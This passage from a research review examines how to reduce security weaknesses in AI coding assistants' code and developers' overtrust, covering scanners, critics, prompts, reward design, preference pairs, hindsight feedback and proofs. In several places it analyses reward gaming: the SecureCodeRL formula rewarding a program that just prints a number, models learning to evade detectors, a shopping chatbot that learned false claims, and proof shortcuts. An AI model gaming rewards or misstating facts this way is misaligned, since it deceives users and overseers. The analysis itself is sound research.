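Suppose a scanner flags 80% of weak suggestions and 10% of secure ones. If 30% of the assistant's suggestions are weak, 1,000 suggestions produce 240 correct alerts and 70 false ones, so 77% of alerts are correct. If a better assistant writes weak code only 2% of the time, the same scanner produces 16 correct alerts and 98 false ones, so only 14% are correct. Developers who find that most alerts are false may start to dismiss them all. Something similar may have happened in Anthropic's test of permission prompts, where testers refused dangerous commands less often as a session went on.

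The opposite mistake is to treat code without an alert as safe. Let c be the share of weak suggestions that the scanner catches, and suppose developers reject all of those. The number of weak suggestions they accept stays the same if their acceptance rate for the weak ones the scanner missed rises to

a_w / (1 − c)

If a_w is 40% and a scanner catches 20% of weaknesses, a rise in a_w to 50% cancels the scanner's benefit, and any larger rise leaves developers worse off than without the scanner. If the scanner catches 80%, a_w would have to rise to 200% to cancel the benefit, which is impossible, so misplaced trust in the scanner can't outweigh its benefit. Real scanners can be very poor at particular tasks, as CodeQL was in Asare and colleagues' tests.

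An AI critic is a model that reads code and describes its faults. McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained critics in 2024 for *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They used RLHF, partly on code into which people had inserted bugs, so the raters knew of at least one fault that a good review should mention. On code with naturally occurring model errors, people preferred the critics' reviews to human ones in 63% of cases, and the critics caught more bugs than paid reviewers did. The critics also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with a critic made fewer false reports than the critic alone and caught about as many real bugs.

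Newer models can find many security weaknesses when someone asks them to, as the agents in Sun and colleagues' experiment did. Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of the data-transfer tool curl, reports in a set of slides that AI analysers find many mistakes that no other tool finds, such as code that breaks a protocol's specification or contradicts its own comments. The project has fixed more than 100 issues that such tools found.

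Stenberg also warns that these tools easily produce more issues than people can handle, and that a person still has to filter, assess and fix them. The project has closed its bug bounty, which paid people for reporting flaws. Stenberg complains that AI has made abuse easy and cheap, and that users can't tell AI's false claims from true ones.

Critics can miss weaknesses too, especially if they run on the same model as the assistant. Copilot missed some when Mousavi and colleagues asked it to review its own OAuth programs. Such a review might make a developer more confident in an insecure program. If a company also trained its critic on developers' reactions, the critic could learn to report the faults developers already recognise and leave out those they find annoying.

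A third aid highlights the parts of a suggestion most likely to be wrong. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos and colleagues tested two versions with 30 programmers. Highlighting the code people were most likely to edit helped them finish faster and make more targeted edits. Highlighting the words the model had rated as improbable gave no benefit over plain text. The study was about programming in general, not security.

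Highlights that mark code the model gave a low probability can miss common weaknesses. A model that has seen `verify=False` many times may write it with high probability, so the line would not be highlighted. Preference tuning could make this worse by raising that probability further if developers preferred code containing the line.

### Changing the assistant's instructions

Another approach is to make the assistant write code with fewer weaknesses, so that developers have fewer to catch. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (Andročec, 2026) tested this approach without developer participants. Claude Code and Codex each built 100 small web applications twice, once from a description alone and once from the same description plus a paragraph of security requirements, such as hashing passwords and checking user input.

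Several scanners then checked all 400 applications. The paragraph reduced the average number of findings per application from about 20 to between 13 and 14. After adjustment for the tool, programming language and complexity, the reduction was 35%. It worked about equally well with both agents. Most of the improvement was in basic settings, such as security headers and cookie options.

The paragraph also increased the number of outside packages that each application declared from about three to more than six. High-severity findings in the applications' own code fell from 103 to 54, but high-severity alerts about packages rose from 198 to 344. Some of the packages were unnecessary. Among applications whose descriptions mentioned no users or accounts, 36 of 38 included a login or session package with the paragraph, compared with 17 of 38 without it.

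Andročec attributes the extra alerts to the agents' choice of packages. Twelve of the applications built with the paragraph used only packages without a complicated installation step, and these had no high-severity package alerts. The 67 that used at least one package that was more complicated to install averaged about five each. He drew up the two lists of packages after seeing the results, so the comparison is only suggestive. It does show a risk that someone reading only the application's own code would miss.

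Asking for secure code once may not be enough. *The Illusion of Secure LLM Code* (2026) reports that basic requests for login code often produced code without defences such as a limit on repeated login attempts. Prompts based on published standards produced stronger password hashing but still left gaps. Repeated follow-up requests worked better than a single prompt, but they depend on developers raising security, and only seven of the 44 developers in Mousavi and colleagues' trial mentioned it to Copilot.

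The maker of an assistant can avoid relying on developers by putting the request in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. Einstein, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SecureForge*, describe an automatic way to write one:

1. The system looks for ordinary coding requests that lead the model to write code that the scanner Semgrep flags. The researchers collected 20 for each of 25 common types of weakness and kept half of them for the final test.
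2. A language model repeatedly rewords the remaining requests. A new wording that produces weak code at least as often as the current one replaces it. One that does so half as often replaces it half the time. This produced 80,000 varied requests that still tended to cause weaknesses.
3. Another model drafts system prompts, reads what Semgrep found in the resulting code, and revises the most successful drafts.

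Even when the researchers asked for secure code and named the weaknesses to avoid, Semgrep flagged the code from leading models 23% of the time. The optimised prompts reduced the rate of flagged code by up to 48%, and the code passed its tests about as often as before. On 203 realistic tasks adapted from the SWE-chat logs, the prompts raised the share of answers that passed the tests without being flagged by up to 13.5%. Writing a prompt for one model cost about $150 on average.

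The 23% is probably too high for ordinary work, because the researchers selected requests that had already caused a weakness. The improvement may also be overstated, because Semgrep both guided the search for a better prompt and scored the result. The prompt may partly have led models to avoid the patterns Semgrep detects. Einstein and colleagues tested only Python code written in a single reply.

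An optimised prompt lowers w but doesn't help developers recognise weak code. Developers might check less carefully if they came to expect secure code, but they would have to become very careless to cancel a large improvement. In the earlier example, 30% of suggestions were weak and developers accepted 40% of both kinds. If a prompt cut w by 48%, a_w would have to rise from 40% to about 93% before the weak share of accepted code returned to 30%. If the prompt cut w by only 20%, a rise to 54% would be enough.

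A company that keeps training on users' reactions could also undo some of the prompt's benefit if developers still prefer the weak versions.

### Bonuses for secure code

A reward for secure code could give developers a reason to reject insecure suggestions, and an assistant tuned on their choices would then learn something about security. In *Security Incentivization*, Rass, Pinzger and colleagues (2026) tried such a reward in a university course. The 84 students worked in 14 teams, and each team built a multiplayer Android game in three stages. Eight teams could earn bonus points for improving their results on three security scanners, and the other six for improving their general code quality. The bonus could raise a student's final mark by a full grade. All the teams received reports on both security and code quality.

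The teams with the security bonus had a median of 0.05 issues per line of code, compared with 0.08 for the others (p = 0.034). The difference was no longer significant when the researchers adjusted for project stage and for whether the code ran on the phone or the server (p = 0.28). Both tests used repeated scans of the same 14 teams. Scans of the same team tend to resemble each other, so the first p-value is probably too low.

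The difference may also have existed before the bonus could have had much effect. Students chose their own course sections, and the researchers assigned whole sections to one bonus or the other. By the end of the first stage, when nobody could yet earn a bonus, the security teams' server code already had about 70% fewer issues. Those teams knew a bonus was coming, but they may just have been better programmers or been taught differently.

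Rass and colleagues also misread one of their own results. They divide each team's issue density at one stage by its density at the stage before, so a ratio above 1 means the code got worse. For server code, the average ratio was 4.9 in the security teams and 2.7 in the others. They interpret the higher figure as greater effort to fix problems, but by their formula it means a larger increase in issues. The difference was not significant and may come from a few teams that started with almost no issues.

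Many of the issues were probably minor or had little to do with security. Even the lower median is 50 issues per 1,000 lines, more than a hundred times the rate of Semgrep findings in SWE-chat's vibe-coded commits. One of the three scanners mainly checks code quality, and the researchers deliberately counted code-quality problems. The researchers did not measure trust or test how students responded to an assistant's suggestions.

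### How strong the evidence is

The table ranks the measures by how strong the evidence is that they would give developers more secure code. A specific instruction comes first because it is the only measure here that a randomised trial found clearly improved the code people handed in. The two kinds of prompt come next, and they have been tested on many programs, but with scanners instead of people.

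Warnings, critics and highlights address overtrust most directly, because they give developers information about a particular piece of code. The evidence for them is weaker than for other measures, so most of the best-supported measures would not correct a developer's misplaced confidence.

| Rank | Measure | Outcome measured | Does it lower overtrust? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Telling developers exactly what to secure | Security of the code that 80 freelancers handed in | Unclear, because it may only change what they ask for |
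| 2 | Security requirements in the request | Scanner findings in 400 applications | Not tested; it lowers the number of weaknesses in the code |
| 3 | Optimised system prompts | Semgrep findings and test results | Not tested; they lower the number of weak suggestions |
| 4 | Warnings about insecure suggestions | Awareness, and acceptance of planted advice, among 76 freelancers | Perhaps partly, but 32% of those warned still accepted weak code as secure |
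| 5 | Scanners and AI critics | Faults found, not developers' decisions | Possibly, but developers may trust the checker too much |
| 6 | Bonuses for secure code | Scanner issues per line in 14 student teams | Not tested |
| 7 | Highlighting uncertain code | Speed and edits of 30 programmers | Not tested for security |

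## Training methods that reward security

System prompts and scanners don't change the training signal, so a company could use both and still reward insecure code each time a developer accepts it. To change the signal, the company could add a security score to the reward, train on pairs in which the secure version is always preferred, or collect judgements only after people have seen the code's consequences. Researchers have tried the first two methods on code, mostly with small models. The evidence on delayed judgement comes from research on shopping advice.

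### A security score in the reward

Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, used reinforcement learning to train a very small model, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, on programming puzzles. Each program earned

R = 0.6·R_func + 0.4·R_sec

R_func measures how well the program works. It is 0.2 for valid Python, 0.4 if the program also runs without an error, and 0.6 if it prints anything. The remaining 0.4 depends on the share of tests the program passes. The researchers gave partial credit because such a small model almost never passes every test, and it would learn nothing from a reward that is nearly always zero. R_sec comes from Bandit, a static analysis tool for Python. It is 1 when Bandit finds nothing and lower when Bandit flags a risky pattern, such as `eval`, which runs a piece of text as code.

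The researchers then tested four versions of the model on 20 puzzles each, and Bandit found no security issues in any of the programs. R_sec was therefore 1 every time and added 0.4 to every reward. Because this constant does not favour one program over another, it cannot train the model to write more secure code. The average rewards in the paper, 0.40 and 0.41, consist almost entirely of this constant.

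Bandit may have flagged some programs during training, but there was little for it to find because the puzzle programs only read input and print an answer, with no passwords, database or network connection. Depending on the version, between 40% and 85% of the programs weren't valid Python, yet they still got full marks for security.

The formula also shows how a model could game the reward:

| Program | R_func | R_sec | R |
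|---|---|---|---|
| Isn't valid Python | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Passes every test, worst security score | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Prints an arbitrary number, passes no test | 0.6 | 1 | 0.76 |
| Passes every test, no findings | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

A program that prints "7" and stops earns about three-quarters of the maximum score. The best version in the pilot passed at least one test on only one of its 20 puzzles. A cruder check that searched the text for risky patterns found more in that version's programs, possibly because those programs were longer and more varied.

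Training on a security score can improve a model only if the model sometimes writes insecure code and the scorer detects it. Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) designed SecCoderX to meet both conditions in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*. They took real vulnerable code, used a language model to suggest what kinds of project it might belong to, and wrote 24,000 ordinary-looking requests likely to produce the same weakness. The scorer was a second model, trained to detect weaknesses and given the one to look for. The researchers chose it over a scanner because scanners are slow, cover a fixed list of weaknesses and often need code that compiles.

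The researchers also had to keep the model from returning empty code, which has no weaknesses. Writing tests for every request would have been impractical, so they rewarded each program for being similar in length and structure to the one the model had written before training. Under their formula, a secure program of similar length that keeps 80% of the original structure scores 7.6 points. An insecure program of similar length scores 2, and an empty answer scores −3.

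Similarity doesn't guarantee that the code works, though, and the detector makes many mistakes. Across four test collections, it caught 81% of the vulnerable samples, but about 41% of the samples it flagged were not vulnerable. A model trained against it could learn to produce the weaknesses the detector misses. Still, the combined score for secure, working code rose by about a tenth on average, and the share of working code hardly changed.

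Neither team combined security with developers' preferences, as the maker of a coding assistant would probably have to. Some algebra shows what that would take. Suppose the maker adds λ points to the preference reward whenever a scanner raises no alarm. If the scanner flags a share q of weak code and a share f of secure code, the secure version gains on average

λ(q − f)

In the earlier example, where 54% of people chose the weak version, the preference reward was 0.16 higher for that version. If a scanner flags 80% of weak code and 10% of secure code, any penalty weight λ above about 0.23 gives the secure version the higher average reward. If the scanner flags only 20% of weak code and still flags 10% of secure code, λ has to exceed 1.6, and false alarms then heavily penalise secure code. If the scanner never flags a particular weakness, no value of λ can make the secure version score higher.

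Some scanners miss most weaknesses. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite a check of code from GitHub Copilot in which CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18% of samples, while people who read the code found it in 74%. If training removed only what CodeQL flagged, CodeQL would find no weaknesses, but about 55% of the samples would still have the targeted one. A language model may be a better scorer. In *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026), a small model trained for the task detected insecure code much better than CodeQL and another static tool.

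### Scoring code step by step

In *SecCodePRM*, Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2026) trained a process reward model, which scores code in steps. A single score for a whole program doesn't show which part was weak. Each step is a block of code between blank lines. Its score is the model's probability that the step is secure minus its probability that the step is vulnerable, so scores range from −1 to 1.

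The overall score gives risky blocks much more weight than safe ones. Suppose a script has two safe blocks that score 0.9 and 0.8, and a third that contains `verify=False` and scores −0.7. A plain average would be 0.33, which looks fairly safe. With the paper's weighting and its adjustable setting at 0.5, the script scores −0.57.

Yu and colleagues suggest that such scores could serve as a training reward, but in their code-writing experiments they used the scores to choose among finished programs. For each of the 119 short tasks in CWEval, a benchmark that runs attacks against the code, a model wrote 20 programs and the scorer picked one.

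| How the program was chosen | 7B model: works | 7B model: works and is secure | 30B model: works | 30B model: works and is secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The writing model's own probabilities | 56.8% | 32.7% | 67.1% | 41.6% |
| A general-purpose process reward model | 57.1% | 38.7% | 73.1% | 47.9% |
| SecCodePRM | 59.7% | 42.9% | 78.2% | 54.6% |

Security improved without any loss of function. But with the 7B model, a scorer with no security training produced more than half of the gain. The two scorers differed by 4.2 percentage points, or five of the 119 tasks. The method also requires generating 20 programs to deliver one.

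A scorer of this kind can learn to treat long code as vulnerable. In two of the available datasets, vulnerable examples were about three times as long as secure ones, so Yu and colleagues excluded both. Otherwise, a model trained on the resulting scores might have learned to write shorter code, perhaps by dropping the checks that make code safe. The scorer is also less reliable on unfinished code. On one collection with human labels, it caught 56% of the vulnerable steps, and fewer than half of the steps it flagged were vulnerable.

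*SecPI* (2026) reports larger gains from training reasoning models to consider security without being asked. Security scores on CWEval were 22 to 30 points higher than for the same models without this training, and 10 to 16 points higher than with a prompt that asked for secure code. Performance remained limited on BaxBench, where a model must build the entire server side of a web application. *SecPI* attributes this to training on small, self-contained problems. *MACGen* (2026) points out that CWEval tests for a single weakness per task, whereas a BaxBench application can have several.

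All these gains started from models well behind the current best, but the newest models still have room to improve. In the CWEval tests by Santos de Moura and colleagues, 13% of GPT-5.6 Sol's programs and 28% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's worked but did not withstand the attack. It isn't known how much the methods above would lower these rates. According to *From Evaluation to Optimisation* (2026), training that rewards security directly is still scarce.

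### Pairs in which the secure version wins

A company that already trains on pairs of outputs could keep its method but change who chooses the preferred output. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* tests this with 3,145 pairs. The researchers took correct solutions to programming puzzles, inserted vulnerabilities into copies, and labelled the originals as preferred. They then compared DPO with supervised training, which uses only the secure version. The table shows how often each model's code was secure on a separate benchmark.

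| Model | Before | DPO | Supervised | Supervised, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 77.4% | 80.9% | 90.3% | 91.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 71.7% | 73.3% | 85.7% | 86.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 75.3% | 76.6% | 88.9% | 88.3% |
| Magicoder 6.7B | 71.2% | 72.4% | 84.2% | 85.1% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 72.1% | 72.7% | 84.9% | 84.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 70.2% | 71.9% | 86.8% | 86.4% |

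Supervised training raised the secure share by an average of 13.8 points and DPO by 1.7.

The researchers explain the difference with an example in which a model gives the preferred answer 30% of the time, the rejected one 20% and a third answer 50%. DPO only trains the model to make the preferred answer far more likely than the rejected one. A model that gives them 20% and 0% of the time meets that objective perfectly, even though it gives the third answer the other 80% of the time. Supervised training pushes the probability of the preferred answer towards 100%.

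Training a model to prefer one answer over another could make it more likely to write a third answer that is just as insecure as the rejected one. For example, a pair might teach a model to prefer the path to the company's certificate file over `verify=False`. The model could satisfy the training by writing `verify=0` more often, which also turns off the certificate check. A company could reduce this risk by collecting several rejected versions of each answer and labelling them cheaply with a model that recognises secure code, like the ones Liu, Nguyen and colleagues trained.

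The paper gives no figures for whether the security-trained models' code still worked, and other evidence suggests this matters a great deal. Wu and colleagues compared SecCoderX with SafeCoder, a supervised method from He and colleagues, and with ProSec, which applies DPO to pairs of vulnerable and fixed code. These are averages over two security benchmarks for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B:

| Extra training | Secure | Works | Combined score |
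|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.6% | 57.3% | 32.5% |
| SafeCoder | 43.7% | 40.4% | 20.2% |
| ProSec | 48.3% | 37.2% | 20.5% |
| SecCoderX | 54.0% | 56.3% | 35.8% |

On one of the two benchmarks, ProSec raised the share of secure code from 61.5% to 69.3%, but the score for working code fell from 54.3% to 25.7%. Developers would reject much of that code, and their rejections would then count against the secure style in the next round of preference tuning.

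Wu and colleagues were testing their own method and had to reproduce ProSec for this model, so the comparison may favor SecCoderX. Security training doesn't always reduce function. SafeCoder improved an older model, CodeLlama-7B, on general coding tests but made the newer Qwen models worse. Supervised training probably moves a model towards the quality of its examples, which improves a weak model and worsens a better one.

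### Feedback after the consequences

Scanners and secure pairs both replace the developer's judgement. Another approach keeps that judgement but gives people better information first. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied chatbots that advise shoppers. The chatbot could see each product's features and the shopper could not. In ordinary RLHF, a rater scores the conversation as soon as it ends, before knowing how the purchase turns out. In the paper's method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a language model first simulates what happens after the purchase, and the rater scores the conversation with that knowledge. During training, a language model also acted as the rater.

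Then 200 people used chatbots trained in the two ways. They rated the service before and after learning whether the product met their needs. The usefulness score is −1 for a product that doesn't meet the need, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest product that meets it.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
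| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual usefulness | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Satisfaction at the end of the conversation was almost identical for the two chatbots, so this rating alone could not have identified the better one. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback had learned to make false claims, such as telling a customer that a television had the 8K resolution they wanted.

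For code, a simulated attacker could present a false certificate to the developer's script. The developer would rate the script after seeing whether it sent the attacker the records. Nobody would have to wait months for a real attack. The developer could still approve `verify=False` for a throwaway test, and would also see if a script was secure but useless because it refused every connection. The simulation would mainly help with weaknesses that developers hadn't noticed.

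Some of the method's protection may not carry over to coding assistants. A chatbot can't change a television's resolution, so it gains nothing by misstating it once raters know the truth. A coding assistant writes the code that the simulation tests, so it could learn to write code that withstands the simulated attacks but remains open to others. Liang and colleagues did not test the method on code, so its effect on whether programs work is also unknown.

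### Proofs in place of opinions

A machine-checked proof needs no rater. Someone states precisely what the code must do or must never do, the model writes a proof that the code complies, and a separate program checks every step. Training could reward the model whenever the checker accepts the proof, and a company could refuse to release code without one. A proof covers every input within the specification, so it checks more than the reward Wen and colleagues tried, which was for passing every test.

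Proofs used to cost too much for most software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). A proof checker can process all of these lines, which are too many for anyone to read.

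EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover only 239 specified ways into the libraries, with inputs under 64 MB and a model of one type of processor and operating system. Within those bounds, the proofs guarantee that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. A script with `verify=False` could meet that standard while sending its records to an attacker. To rule this out, someone would have to write a different requirement, such as "never send data before validating the server's certificate".

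A model rewarded for proofs could look for requirements that are easy to satisfy. A program that does nothing never crashes, for example, so the requirements must also cover what the program should do. The model could also slip in an unproved assumption. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that the company watched for such shortcuts and never caught Claude Opus taking one. But a mistake in the definitions that the checker takes for granted weakened one of the theorems, so people still have to read those definitions carefully.

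Anthropic's project verified existing libraries, so it is evidence for using proofs as an acceptance test rather than as a reward. Theorem's *lf-lean* is closer to a training signal. The company built a tool that derives the requirements for a faithful translation from existing source code, then grades a model's translation and proof against them. Models completed 97% of 1,276 statements from a textbook without help. Translation suits this approach because the old code defines what is correct. For a new feature, a person would have to decide what to require.

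### How fewer weaknesses could reduce checking

These methods aim to lower w, the share of suggestions that are weak. None of the studies of code measured a_w, the share of weak suggestions that developers accept, or asked developers how secure they thought the code was.

Better code could even lead developers to check less. A developer who weighs the time that checking takes will check a suggestion when

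w × d × L > c

Here c is the time a check takes, d is the share of weaknesses it finds, and L is the time the developer expects to lose if a weakness is missed. If a check takes 5 minutes and finds 60% of weaknesses, and a missed weakness would take 100 minutes of the developer's time, checking is worthwhile only when w is above 8.3%.

At a weakness rate of 9%, 1,000 suggestions include 90 weak ones, and a developer who checks every suggestion accepts 36 of them. If training lowers the rate to 8% and the developer stops checking as a result, they accept all 80 weak suggestions, more than twice as many as before. Without checks, the rate has to fall to 3.6% before the number returns to 36. As with the optimised prompts, a large improvement would still help, but a modest one could do harm if it leads people to stop checking. Stopping may even be sensible for the developer, who saves time while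 the software's users bear most of the risk.

Real developers don't know w, and they may judge an assistant mainly by whether its code runs. SecCodePRM selected code that was more secure, but that code also worked more often. If an assistant improved in both ways, developers could come to trust it because its code works and check it less, even if its security had barely improved.

The available evidence on what happens when the weakness rate falls is indirect. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite research in which novices overestimated how reliable AI output was and spent less time verifying it. In Anthropic's test of permission prompts, people refused a dangerous command less often after approving many others. Neither study varied the weakness rate.

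Researchers could test for a loss of vigilance by randomly assigning developers to an assistant that writes weak code either 30% or 5% of the time. After a few weeks, they would plant identical weak suggestions in both groups' work, as in the ideal experiment described earlier, using only a few per person so that the overall rates hardly changed. About 390 planted suggestions per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in acceptance from 40% to 50%, though the study would need somewhat more to allow for each developer's habits. Researchers could also ask both groups to estimate how much of their assistant's code was weak, to see whether their trust reflected the difference in rates.
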